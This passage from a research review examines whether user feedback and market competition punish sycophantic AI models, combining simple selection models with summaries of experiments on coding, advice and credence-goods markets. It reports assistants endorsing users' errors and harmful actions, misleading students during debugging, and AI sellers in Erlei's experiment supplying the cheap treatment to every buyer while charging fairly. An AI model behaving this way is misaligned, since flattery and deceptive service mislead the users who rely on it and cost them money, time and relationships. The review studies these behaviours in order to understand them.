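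Emotional charge matters separately from checkability. If agreement is four times as pleasant, $v = 4$ and the threshold rises to 0.8. Flattery then keeps its market share even at $q = 0.8$, where it almost disappeared before, and at $q = 0.05$ it takes 99.9% of the market in ten periods. Someone who has spent a year on a software design might value agreement this much, even if she could test parts of the design. Other questions are hard to check, but users care little about the answer. With $v = 0.1$ and $q = 0.05$, the flattering assistant's share falls from 50% to 43%. So difficulty of checking doesn't favor flattery unless users take some pleasure in the agreement. If $v$ exceeds $L$, flattery spreads even when users see every error, because they value the agreement more than they mind the mistake.

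Because $q$ is the share of failures that users both notice and blame on the assistant, it can be low even when their checks are good. Suppose programmers notice nine failures in ten but blame the assistant for only one in five of those. Then $q$ is 0.18, which is below the threshold, so flattery still spreads among them.

The equation above treats all the benefit of agreement as taste. To add inference, suppose that an agreeable error which never comes to light also improves the user's opinion of the assistant by $u$. The flattering assistant's advantage on a wrong query becomes $v + (1-q)u - qL$, and the threshold becomes

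$$q^* = \frac{v + u}{L + u}$$

With $u = 1$ and the original numbers, it rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Feedback reduces the inference part of the demand in two ways, because when a user discovers an error, the assistant loses $L$ and also doesn't get the undeserved credit.

### One assistant for both groups

If an assistant flatters either everyone or no one, the programmer's reactions and the brother's pull on a single trait. Let $x$ now be the strength of that trait, the share of wrong queries on which the assistant agrees, and let $w$ be the checkable group's selection weight, meaning its share of influence over which version the company keeps. The other group has weight $1 - w$. With $q = 0.8$ for the first group and $q = 0.05$ for the second, and the other numbers as before,

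$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x(1-x)\,m\,\big[-3w + 0.75(1-w)\big]$$

The bracket is negative when the checkable group has more than 20% of the selection weight ($w > 0.2$), so flattery then declines for everyone. A fairly small group of programmers would protect a much larger group of people seeking advice, because programmers feel the errors much more strongly than advice seekers feel the benefit.

A group's selection weight can differ from its share of users. If programmers are 10% of users but each counts three times as much because they pay more, their weight is 25%, above the 20% needed to keep the assistant candid. If advice seekers click the rating buttons more often, their weight grows. The weight programmers need rises from 20% to 56% if agreement is four times as pleasant for the advice seekers. It rises to 50% if programmers are wrong in only 10% of queries and advice seekers in 40%, because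 programmers then meet agreeable errors less often.

When programmers' weight is below the threshold, the flattery spreads into code. At a weight of 15%, it grows slowly, and programmers get more agreeable errors than they would tolerate if they had an assistant to themselves. Some will move to a competitor, which lowers the weight of those who remain. Once all the programmers have left, the flattery grows four times as fast.

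If an assistant can instead flatter users about their quarrels and stay strict about their code, each kind of query has its own equation with its own $q$ and $v$, and flattery appears where the argument predicts. Yang and colleagues found that two kinds of sycophancy moved in opposite directions during training, which gives some reason to think real models are closer to this case.

### What the model assumes

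Several of the simplifications change the result in ways that are easy to work out.

| Assumption | What happens if it is false |
|---|---|
| Users can switch freely | If an employer chooses the assistant, or users stay for their saved conversations, the shares hardly move whatever $q$ is |
| The user bears the whole cost of an error | If half of it falls on someone else, such as the sister, the threshold doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 |
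| The candid assistant never corrects a user who is right | If it does so 5% of the time, at an annoyance cost of 1, the threshold rises to 0.24 |
| A candid assistant exists | If every assistant flatters, unhappy users have nothing better to copy and can only stop using AI |
| Companies follow users' reactions | A company that trains against flattery, or for it, can move the share in either direction |
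| Each agreement gives the same pleasure $v$ | Flattery can settle at a moderate level |
| The probability $q$ is fixed | Users check less as assistants improve, so flattery can come back |

A constant $v$ doesn't fit the experiment by Conlon and Schwardmann, whose extra-sycophantic chatbot was less popular than the ordinary one. To allow for too much flattery, suppose an amount $s$ gives pleasure $2s - s^2$, which is greatest at $s = 1$, and causes a loss of $5s$ from errors. Users are then most satisfied at $s = 1 - 2.5q$. At $q = 0.05$ this is 0.875, a little less than users would like if errors did no harm. At $q = 0.2$ it is 0.5, and it reaches zero at $q = 0.4$. In this model, better checking reduces flattery gradually, and even users who never find out about errors want no more than $s = 1$.

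Bashir and colleagues modeled what happens when checking is optional and lowers the user's payoff. Developers can build a safe product or save money by building an unsafe one, and users decide whether to adopt it and how often to check. Some users check every time until they see three good results in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. Bashir and colleagues ran simulations in which the fine for an unsafe product was smaller than the cost of making it safe, so developers' choices depended largely on the users.

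When checking took little effort, developers settled on safe products. When it took moderate effort, the simulation cycled: users stopped checking once products were safe, developers began to cut corners, and users started checking again. When it took a lot of effort, users stopped checking, developers took advantage, and most users eventually gave up on the technology. The simulation didn't include flattering products or users who enjoyed being misled, but developers would have the same opportunity to offer flattery whenever users checked less.

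A simple way to include this is to let $q$ grow with the amount of flattery, say $q = 0.8x$. With $v = 1$ and $L = 5$, the flattering assistant loses users when its share is above 25% and gains them when it is below, so it settles at a quarter of the market even though users could check the task well. If users were slow to notice changes in how common flattery was, the share would swing around 25% instead of settling there, much as in the simulated cycles.

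### Markets without repeat customers

In the replicator model, the only check on a flattering assistant is that users leave after a bad experience. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) reports an experiment that shows what can happen without that check. Four sellers competed for four buyers in a one-time market for a credence good. Each buyer had either a big or a small problem, and only the seller could tell which. The expensive treatment solved both kinds of problem, and the cheap one solved only the small kind. Buyers who didn't trust any seller could take a small guaranteed payment instead.

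Erlei compared three conditions. With no rules, sellers could give the cheap treatment and charge for the expensive one. Under "verifiability", buyers saw which treatment they got and paid its price, but didn't learn whether it was the one they needed. Under "liability", sellers had to solve the problem. In theory, verifiability and competition together should remove the reason to cheat, because buyers will avoid any seller who makes more profit on one treatment than on the other, so sellers will price both to make the same profit.

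When copies of Claude 3.5 Sonnet played both buyers and sellers, every buyer approached a seller if there was liability, and none did otherwise. When people bought from the AI sellers, the market achieved 37% to 38% of the possible gains with no rules, 39% to 43% with verifiability, and 83% to 84% with liability. Without liability, markets with human sellers did better than those with AI sellers, achieving 61% and 65% of the possible gains, because most human sellers were honest even though cheating would have earned them more.

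One variant is especially bad for the theory. Erlei gave the AI sellers data from the human market, and under verifiability they set prices with equal profit on both treatments, which removed the reason to cheat. Two thirds of the buyers came, about the same share as with human sellers. But the AI sellers still gave everyone the cheap treatment, including buyers whose problems it couldn't solve. Erlei had instructed these sellers to care only about their own earnings, and they ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how current assistants behave by default.

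The man with the sister has something similar to verifiability in the experiment. He can reread every word of the advice, but he can't tell whether it was the advice he needed, so his $q$ stays close to zero. Liability works differently, because it moves the cost $L$ from the buyer to the seller, who then has a reason to avoid errors that the buyer would never notice. Disclosure also helped when human sellers chose a goal for their AI. The market without rules achieved 74% of the possible gains when buyers could see the choice, compared with 52% when they couldn't, and the share of buyers who picked a purely self-interested AI fell from 53% to 11%. Buyers may therefore be able to judge an assistant's goal even when they can't judge its answers. However, the experimenter guaranteed that the disclosed goals were true, and a company's description of its training has no such guarantee.

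### When future sales depend on accuracy

Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025), in *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, model a market where customers do return. Sellers buy answers from a large AI model, can spend effort checking them, and resell them to users. Some answers are hallucinations, meaning false answers that the AI makes up. A user can't see how much effort the seller makes, but she always notices a hallucination and then leaves for good. The seller will therefore make an effort $e$ only if

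$$c(e) \le \delta\,[h(0) - h(e)]\,V$$

Here $c(e)$ is the cost of the effort, $h(0)$ and $h(e)$ are the hallucination rates without and with it, and $V$ is what the seller expects to earn from a continuing customer. The factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, sets how much future earnings count. If $\delta$ is zero, as in Erlei's one-time market, sellers make no effort.

The model assumes that users notice every hallucination ($q = 1$). If they notice only a fraction $q$, the right-hand side is multiplied by $q$. Suppose that checking costs 0.10 per answer, lowers the error rate by 10 percentage points, and protects a customer worth 2, with $\delta = 0.95$. The right-hand side is then 0.19 at $q = 1$, so checking is profitable. If the customer's value stays fixed, checking becomes unprofitable once users notice fewer than about 53% of errors. This calculation applies to errors that nobody wants.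 The seller has even less reason to prevent an agreeable error, because it also pleases the user at first.

The model's main result is that effort rises with the share of high-stakes users, who lose more from errors, because all users get the same contract and sellers design it for the average user. In a numerical example, sellers also switch to a more expensive and more accurate AI model once high-stakes users exceed about 26% of the market. Low-stakes users then get better answers, and pay more for them, because other customers need the accuracy more. Programmers similarly protect advice seekers in the shared-assistant model, and in both cases the protection depends on the more demanding group noticing errors.

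Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that markets such as law and medicine will produce more heavily verified AI services. High stakes raise the loss $L$ from an error, but users in those fields often learn about errors late or never, which lowers $q$, and the pressure on the seller depends on the product $qL$. If a patient would notice only one wrong answer in fifty, the harm from an error has to be 50 times as large as the pleasure she gets from agreement before she would leave a flattering assistant.

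## Whether users who see results penalize agreeable errors

In the last section's model, a user who blames an assistant for an error likes it less and may leave. Premise 2 is that real people do blame the assistant and react the same way. Experiments support this when people see the right answer to each question straight after the assistant has answered. The evidence is much weaker when people see only how their work turned out, as the programmer usually does.

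### An assistant that always agreed

The experiment closest to the premise is a small one in *Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, December 2024). Carro asked 100 people recruited online three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to affirm enthusiastically whatever the user said and never to correct anyone. Participants wrote down a first answer, consulted the assistant and then gave a final answer. They had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the other two.

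Within each group, Carro showed half the participants the right answer after each question, before the next one. This is about as good as outcome feedback gets, because it was free, immediate and independent of the assistant. Participants also rated their trust in AI models on an eight-item questionnaire before and after the task.

| Assistant | Correct answers | Reported trust | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
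| Sycophantic | Shown | Fell | 0.0016 |
| Sycophantic | Not shown | No significant change | 0.2609 |
| Ordinary | Shown | Rose | 0.0114 |
| Ordinary | Not shown | Rose | 0.0304 |

Trust in the flattering assistant fell significantly only among people who saw the answers, which seems to fit premise 2. But a significant fall in one group and a non-significant change in the other don't show that the groups differed, and Carro reports no test of whether showing the answers made the fall larger. With about 25 people in each group, a real fall among those who didn't see the answers could easily have gone undetected.

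Carro concludes that people distrust sycophancy whether or not they can verify the answers. Among those who never saw the answers, 16 used the flattering assistant and followed it on all three questions. Of these, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate, and 12 blamed its habit of agreeing with them. So some people can recognize flattery without feedback and still follow it.

Participants' behavior is in some ways more informative than what they reported. On all three questions, 47 of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT used it and followed its answers, compared with 29 of the 50 with the flattering version. Of those 29, 16 had received no feedback and 13 had received it. If each group had 25 people, that is 64% without feedback and 52% with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants also had little reason to care about errors, because Carro paid them a flat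 £1.50 for completing the task, whereas the programmer lost an afternoon to one.

Carro rejected another 70 participants, either because they hadn't followed instructions or because the customized assistant had malfunctioned by putting accuracy ahead of agreement. The second reason could apply only to the flattering group, so the people left in the two groups may have differed from the start.

The flattery was also very crude, as Carro acknowledges, and it is unclear whether participants objected to the tone or to the wrong answers. About 38% of the flattered participants said they would keep using language models under other conditions, such as with standard ChatGPT. They blamed the odd version they had been given, but real users of a mildly flattering assistant couldn't do that so easily.

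Subtler agreement might even have raised trust. In an experiment with 224 people reported in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025), a chatbot that agreed with users' opinions seemed less authentic and lowered their trust if it also paid them compliments. If its tone was neutral, agreement seemed authentic and raised trust. Carro's assistant combined compliments with agreement, but the programmer's assistant simply accepted her diagnosis and wrote a patch.

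### Advisers with a visible record

The closest study to a larger replication tests advisers that are wrong, whether or not they flatter. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with about a thousand people. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first three experiments, the adviser was an AI model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four of these questions, it argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the researchers recorded how often the participant gave in.

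In the first experiment, participants saw the correct answer after each conversation. On the fifth question, 95% gave in to an adviser that had always been right, 80% to one that had been right half the time, and 61% to one that had always been wrong. In the second experiment, nobody saw the correct answers, and the adviser's record made no difference. The shares who gave in were 90%, 88% and 89%.

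Because those two experiments took place at different times, Jones and colleagues ran a third in which they randomly assigned who got feedback. For the fifth question, they used the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so anyone who gave in exchanged a right answer for a wrong one. With feedback, 67% gave in to the adviser with the perfect record and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

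This is the best evidence for premise 2, since people became much less willing to believe an adviser after seeing it fail. But in the first experiment they were still too trusting. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is, and then sees it get its first four answers wrong, should think there is about a one in six chance that its next answer is right. Yet 61% followed it, on questions where they had been least sure of themselves.

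In the third experiment, feedback also made people more willing to follow the adviser with the perfect record, which then talked 67% of them out of a correct answer. Real assistants are right most of the time, so a user who sees every result will usually see the assistant succeed. Suppose she is wrong in one query out of ten and the assistant endorses half of those mistakes. That adds five errors to every hundred answers, which she could easily take for ordinary unreliability. To penalize flattery in particular, she would have to notice that these errors occur when she is wrong.

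Jones and colleagues didn't test whether people notice when an adviser's errors tend to agree with them. The always-wrong adviser made four errors, two endorsing the participant's mistake and two contradicting a correct answer, and participants may well have reacted differently to the two kinds. People also struggled to work out why the adviser failed. Those who had seen it fail every time thought it about as likely that it had made honest mistakes (5.7 on a seven-point scale) as that someone had instructed it to mislead them (5.9). A user who attributes an agreeable error to ignorance will look for a more knowledgeable assistant, which won't necessarily be more frank.

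The fourth experiment, which also gave feedback, compared GPT-5 with human advisers. On the last question, 90% of people gave in to GPT-5 if it had been right four times, and 55% if it had been right only twice. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. People may therefore penalize errors by AI advisers more than errors by human ones, although they also believed the AI more from the start.

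Older research on human advisers found a similar effect of feedback. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, had participants, mostly students, guess people's weights from photographs, with a better chance of a cash prize for accurate guesses. Each participant got estimates from an invented adviser who was either about 95% or about 30% confident, and either right or wrong on all of the first five photographs. When participants learned the true weight each time, they rated confident advisers who were wrong least credible, at 2.23 out of 5, compared with 2.84 for hesitant advisers who were wrong. An assistant that endorses a mistake emphatically may therefore lose more credibility than one that endorses it cautiously, if the user sees the result.

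In a second experiment with 377 participants, those who got no feedback responded to the adviser's confidence but not accuracy. They moved their estimates 93% of the way toward a confident adviser's figure and 60% of the way toward a hesitant one's.

Other participants could buy feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, when a perfect guess earned two. Of these, 44% ever bought any. The share was 53% among people with a hesitant adviser and 35% among people with a confident one, although confident advisers were wrong just as often. Users may likewise check an assistant less when it agrees with them. The programmer already believed that the payment company was at fault, so an assistant that firmly agrees gives her less reason to spend a minute placing and refunding a test order.

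Premise 2 requires that people can switch advisers, but none of these experiments let them. Moore and Joseph Radzevick studied advisers who compete for customers in "Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)" (2011). An early account of Moore's research, Crossing Wall Street's *Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, reports that people preferred confident advice so strongly that they would forgive a poor track record. Moore argued that competition could therefore push advisers to exaggerate how sure they were. If AI users choose the same way, an assistant that confidently agrees with them might not lose many customers over its visible errors.

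Other evidence suggests that people can be too harsh on errors. Meloso and colleagues ran a laboratory game in which reporters made forecasts and evaluators judged them once the outcome was known. The game tests a reputational incentive that Gentzkow and Shapiro describe in newspapers, where a reporter may shade a forecast to look well informed. Evaluators gave too much weight to accuracy because they treated a correct forecast as a sign of honesty. This mistake reduced reporters' incentive to misreport and improved the information they passed on. Users who judged assistants this way would penalize flattery more than perfectly rational users would, but only when they saw the outcomes.

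### Scores on the screen

People at work usually see a program that crashes or runs slowly, or a score lower than they hoped, rather than the right answer to a question they have just discussed. Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of feedback in *Invisible Saboteurs*. They gave 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning two faulty programs to repair, one that predicted who had a high income and one that predicted the quality of wine.

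Each program contained four planted errors. In the income data, for example, one group outnumbered the other by ten to one, so a model that put everyone in the larger group would be right 91% of the time without finding anyone in the smaller group. The same program set no limit on the model's complexity, so the model fitted its training data too closely and did worse on new cases. The wine program left its measurements on different scales and kept extreme values in the data. Each program had a function that displayed several performance measures, including accuracy and the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's positive predictions that are right with the share of actual positives it finds.

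Students repaired one program with a sycophantic chatbot and the other with a more candid one, and had 10 to 15 minutes for each. Both chatbots used GPT-4.1. Before either chatbot replied, another AI model that had the solutions identified any misconceptions in the student's message and passed them to the chatbot. The researchers instructed the sycophantic chatbot to support the student's beliefs anyway, while the candid one got no such instruction and tended to correct the misconceptions. The researchers also asked students to start by giving their own theories about what was wrong, which gave the sycophantic chatbot something to agree with.

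With the candid chatbot, students closed 49% of the gap in F1 score between the broken program and a fully repaired one. With the sycophantic chatbot they closed 5%, which was indistinguishable from no improvement. They brought similar numbers of misconceptions to each chatbot and relied on each about equally often, but the sycophantic one led them to spend much more time on bad advice. Only the candid chatbot made students less confident in their wrong beliefs.

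Even so, students rated the two chatbots about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. When the researchers asked what differences they had noticed, 17 of the 24 (71%) mentioned nothing related to sycophancy. Twelve of these saw no difference, and five mentioned differences such as tone, formatting or the depth of explanations. The other seven described something like excessive agreement.

Students noticed a difference in their results, rating the improvement in their program higher after working with the candid chatbot, but they didn't blame the sycophantic one. One thought he had done worse because he had asked uninformed questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternatives because she hadn't asked for any. These explanations were reasonable, since the students had worked on different programs with the two chatbots and a low score might have meant a harder program. They could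 see on the screen how well a program was doing, but not how well it would have done with the other chatbot.

The harm was also gradual. The programmer's failed test order was a single event that could be traced to the patch, whereas a student with the sycophantic chatbot mostly lost time. One student asked a misconceived question about the wine program and got code unrelated to the real problem. He took the reply as a sign that he was on the right track and spent several more exchanges trying to make the code run. "When I don't know, I just follow the chatbot," he said afterwards. He could see the code was failing but treated this as a fault to repair with the chatbot's help.

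Users could also penalize the candid chatbot for correcting them. One student believed that the income model wasn't overfitting (following its training data too closely) because it used only six kinds of information. The chatbot correctly told him that it was. He ignored the advice, didn't fix the model, and later gave the chatbot a low rating for reliability because he still thought it was wrong. This is the inference described in the last section, in which a user marks down a well-informed adviser for contradicting him. He never tried the correction, so he saw no result that could have changed his mind.

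With only 24 students, Bo and colleagues could have missed a moderate difference in the ratings. Their candid chatbot received a list of the student's misconceptions, which made it more corrective than an ordinary assistant, so the performance gap is probably larger than it would be between two commercial products. Fifteen minutes is also a short time to learn an assistant's habits. Several students who first said they had noticed no differences named some when the interviewer asked them to think harder.

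Experience with chatbots may help users resist sycophancy. On a scale from −100 to 100, sycophancy lowered the accuracy of students' beliefs by about 22 points among those who seldom used chatbots and about 4 points among frequent users. This is compatible with Conlon and Schwardmann's decision experiment, in which AI advice moved frequent users further from their initial leanings. Neither result shows that experience causes the resistance, since people who are hard to mislead may find chatbots more useful and so use them more.

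Visible results may still have helped the candid chatbot a little. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026), about 400 people discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. In a separate test with repeated pushback, a version instructed to put accuracy first was right 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the unmodified model and 9% for a strongly sycophantic version. But participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the unmodified model. Neither task gave them a result that could have exposed an error. By contrast, the students who could see their scores rated a candid chatbot and a sycophantic one similarly. The two studies differ too much for a firm comparison, but feedback may remove candor's disadvantage in ratings before it gives candor any advantage.

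### Experienced developers

The students were beginners, and premise 2 might hold better for people who write code for a living. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, studied such people in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI tools. The developers expected the tools to cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed the tools had cut it by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI.

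The trial measured speed, not flattery, but it shows how a penalty can fail among experts. The developers judged individual answers harshly. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they read every line of code it produced. But they didn't add up the minutes they spent prompting, waiting and rejecting, and they never saw how long the same task would have taken without AI. Most kept using the same coding tool after the trial ended. The programmer could likewise reject many bad patches and still believe that the assistant was saving her time.

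METR's finding that AI slowed developers down is out of date. In a follow-up reported in February 2026, developers from the original trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones 4% less, though both uncertainty ranges included no effect. METR warned that these estimates were unreliable because some developers no longer wanted to take part if that meant working without AI, and others held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. This reluctance shows strong demand for AI but is little evidence about demand for sycophancy. The gap between the time developers thought they had saved and the time they actually saved is still the result from the original trial that bears on premise 2.

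Developers do complain about flattery. In July 2025, a user of Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, filed a public bug report titled "Claude says 'You're absolutely right!' about everything", and hundreds of others endorsed it. This looks like the penalty premise 2 predicts, from the users it describes.

The example in the report concerns tone, however. Claude Code asked whether it should remove an unnecessary piece of code, the user replied "Yes please", and Claude Code answered "You're absolutely right!" The user had made no claim, so the tool made no agreeable error. In other cases the phrase may be accurate, as when a developer points out a bug and the tool concedes it.

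An agreeable tone can still work as a warning. Several students in the study by Bo and colleagues said they had learned to associate an upbeat, agreeable manner in everyday chatbots with unreliable answers, and one said he would rather have a rude chatbot. Others found the friendliness encouraging. People who distrust a friendly tone might check more carefully when they notice it, but they would get no such warning from an assistant that agreed in a flat, professional voice.

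Users who complain also don't necessarily leave. Anthropic said in September 2025 that use of Claude Code had grown more than tenfold in three months, while the complaint was gathering support. Developers may have stayed because the tool was good at writing code, and the growth doesn't show that they would have refused a franker version. One remedy proposed in the bug report was to delete the phrase and leave the rest of each reply unchanged. The programmer with the double charges would then have received the same wrong diagnosis and useless patch, without the compliment.

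## What people seeking advice or emotional support prefer and learn

The man who missed his sister's birthday dinner cannot run a test order to check the advice he gets. According to premise 3, people like him enjoy validation and get no feedback on outcomes that would spoil their enjoyment. Several experiments have measured how much people enjoy validation. There is less evidence about feedback, because few researchers have asked people weeks later what came of the advice.

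### How often assistants take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues ran three tests on 11 models, and one of the tests used the Reddit quarrels described earlier. In another, the models answered 3,027 requests for personal advice that forum users or professional columnists had already answered. The human answers endorsed what the person had done or planned in 39% of cases. The models did so 48% more often, which seems to mean 48 percentage points. The last test used 6,560 statements in which people described doing something that could harm themselves or others, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto their work. The models endorsed the action in 47% of cases.

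In the version that *Science* published in March 2026, Cheng and colleagues write that models affirm users' actions 49% more often than people do. That figure appears to be the average of 48, 51 and 47. Two of those numbers are measured against a human rate of zero, because the forum had blamed the writer in every quarrel the researchers used and the harmful statements came without human replies. The percentages also exclude replies that neither clearly endorsed nor clearly criticized the action. For the typical model, 885 of the 3,027 advice requests remained. Cheng and colleagues report that counting the vaguer replies in other ways gave the same pattern, so the gap is probably real, but its exact size means little.

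Forum advice is also an odd standard for good advice. *When AI Gives Advice* reports two studies in which experts compared top-voted Reddit advice with advice from language models. The experts ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness and warmth. Some people may therefore return to an assistant because it gives better advice than a forum would, not because they want sycophancy.

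### Do people prefer the validating assistant?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people to test the effects of validating replies. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four Reddit posts about a quarrel. The forum had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had not. Some participants read a reply that gave GPT-4o's verdict, and others read a reply in the same style that followed the forum's reasoning. In the third experiment, 800 people discussed a real quarrel of their own for eight rounds with a chatbot that either defended or condemned their conduct.

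Participants who got validation felt more in the right and were less willing to repair the relationship, which the researchers measured by asking whether they should apologize, do something to make the situation better or change something about themselves. For real quarrels, the sense of being in the right was 25% higher and willingness to repair was 10% lower. For imagined quarrels, the sense of being in the right was 43% to 62% higher and willingness to repair was 21% to 28% lower, perhaps because people don't have strong prior views about someone imaginary. Telling participants that a person rather than an AI had written the reply made no significant difference.

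The validating replies also mentioned the other person less often and said less about that person's point of view. The man would have heard little about how his sister saw the evening.

In the live chats, participants who got validation rated their likelihood of using the assistant again for similar questions 13% higher, or about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale. They also trusted it 8% to 9% more. This was probably partly because they misjudged the quality of the replies, and not only because they liked praise, since they called the validating assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as other participants said this of the condemning one.

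The 13% is a weak measure of demand for sycophancy, though, because people reported their intentions minutes after a single conversation, and the only alternative was the condemning assistant.

Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 people to describe a personal situation and discuss it briefly with three assistants, labeled only A, B and C. One was sycophantic, agreeing with and supporting the user, one stayed neutral and offered several perspectives, and one questioned the user's reasoning. When asked which assistant they would most like to keep talking to, 54.6% of participants chose the sycophantic one, compared with about 33% expected by chance. The result didn't depend significantly on the topic or on which assistant people tried first.

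People who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely than the others to say that their choice understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging assistant to say that their choice was the easiest to talk to. They were no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. Those who picked the challenging assistant more often said that its advice was the most objective. Many participants seem to have known which assistant would test their thinking and chosen another one.

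People say beforehand that they want something different. In a separate study by the same team, 228 people rated understanding and recognition as much more important from someone close to them than from an AI, but practical advice as about equally important from both. A person might therefore open a chat for practical advice and return because the assistant was comforting.

Sycophantic AI also looked less harmful when compared with a neutral assistant. In an additional experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 1,099 people discussed a conflict once with either a sycophantic or a neutral assistant. The sycophantic one did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. The two teams asked different questions, so the results don't contradict each other, but some of the effect on repair that Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the condemning assistant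 pushing people toward an apology.

Still, 45.4% of the people in the choice study picked an assistant that didn't flatter them. If they are typical, a company that offered only flattering assistants would disappoint many of its users who want advice.

### Agreement and tone

People might prefer the validating assistant because it agrees with them or because it is nicer to them. Naveed and Fain had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of the same model. On a five-point scale, participants rated the accuracy-focused version 3.66 for respect, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic version, and 3.76 for satisfaction, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model. The two sycophantic versions did no better than the unmodified model, which already agreed with users' stated views most of the time.

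People became less confident in their opinion after 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 3.6% of discussions with the unmodified model. This may have counted against the accuracy-focused version, because losing confidence doesn't feel like the result of a good conversation, even though it might be on a question like the four-day week.

In their other study, 198 people wrote two emails, one complaining about the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbors, and revised them after feedback from one of the same four versions. An AI grader that wasn't told which version had given the feedback scored the drafts from 0 to 5. Average scores rose by 0.24 to 0.34 points, and final quality didn't differ significantly between the versions. Users of the sycophantic versions therefore had no noticeable loss in quality. The emails were easy, so the results may not apply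 to harder writing.

Naveed and Fain point out that their instructions changed tone and agreement together. The accuracy-focused version was supposed to be respectful, but it was also less warm and validating, so participants may have objected to the change in tone or the change in agreement. The choice study has a milder form of the same problem. Ibrahim and colleagues produced neutral replies by having a second model remove any validating or affirming language from the first model's answer. The result may have seemed colder than an impartial person would be.

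In one of the imagined-quarrel experiments, Cheng and colleagues did vary tone separately, writing each verdict in both a neutral style and the style of a close friend. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the quarrel. But validation raised their stated likelihood of using the AI again by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale when the tone was neutral, compared with an estimated increase of about 0.26 points when it was friendly.

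That second result barely reached statistical significance and comes from people reading one reply about someone else's quarrel. If it holds up, an assistant that kindly told the man he owed his sister an apology would lose far fewer users than one that told him curtly. Much of the apparent demand for sycophancy would then be demand for warmth, which a candid assistant can also provide.

### Why bad advice seldom looks bad

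A preference for flattering AI wouldn't be enough to make premise 3 true. Advice seekers would also have to miss the signs that its advice was having bad effects.

The man is likely to miss it. The damage took two months to show, and by then he may not remember exactly what the assistant told him about the dinner. He also can't know how an apology would have gone.

Validation makes this worse because it tends to steer people toward whatever action produces the least information about whether the advice was good. If the assistant had told him to apologize, his sister would have answered within a day or so, and he could have judged the advice by her answer. By keeping his distance, he gets no answer. Frank advice often leads people to do something awkward that has a visible result, while flattering advice tells them to wait for somebody else to act.

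The assistant also heard only one side. Suppose the man didn't mention that he had missed last year's dinner too. If he later realizes that the advice was bad, he can blame what he left out, much as one of the students with the faulty programs blamed his own uninformed questions. That is partly fair, but a good adviser would have asked whether this had happened before. Someone who has never thought of that question won't notice that the assistant failed to ask it.

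### Following a chatbot's advice

The largest study of what people do with such advice is *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Most spent 20 minutes talking to GPT-4o about a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked to it about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone whether they had followed any advice and how they were.

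About 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the advice. So did 59.5% of the hobby group, which suggests that some people were just inclined to say yes, or had done small things they might have done anyway. But people weren't noticeably more careful when more was at stake. Among those with the most severe problems, 62% reported following the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for advice that was hard to reverse or had large consequences.

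Following the advice left people no better off than talking about hobbies. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the hobby group, but at the follow-up there was no difference. Rates of worsening depression and anxiety symptoms were roughly 6% to 8% in every group.

This is somewhat reassuring about harm, but the evidence is limited. The researchers filtered out potentially harmful replies before anyone saw them, although they would have had to remove only about 0.09% of messages. They also studied a single conversation and didn't compare a flattering adviser with a candid one.

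The result is more discouraging for learning from feedback. Even in a study with 2,302 participants, a control group and a battery of questionnaires, later well-being did not distinguish people who had received personal advice from people who had talked about gardening. One person has little hope of telling good advice from bad from their own well-being afterward.

People's own impressions didn't help them learn which assistant to trust either, because those impressions were positive whatever the advice was. When rating out of five how much the advice had made them feel better, people who had followed it scored it about one point higher than those who hadn't, and the difference was just as large in the hobby group. People who act on advice may be more motivated, or may like to think that what they did was worthwhile.

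Luettgau and colleagues also had an AI model score how sycophantic each conversation was. The overall score didn't predict whether people followed the advice. When the researchers later split the score into parts, they found that people were more likely to follow the advice in conversations with more flattery of the user, and also in those with more validation seeking. They hadn't planned this analysis or varied flattery at random, so it is only a hint that praise makes advice more persuasive.

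*Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people seldom adopted moral advice that an AI had justified badly. This protects users from poorly justified advice, but an assistant can justify an agreeable verdict quite well. For example, "She could have called you to ask if something was wrong" is a decent reason for the man to be annoyed.

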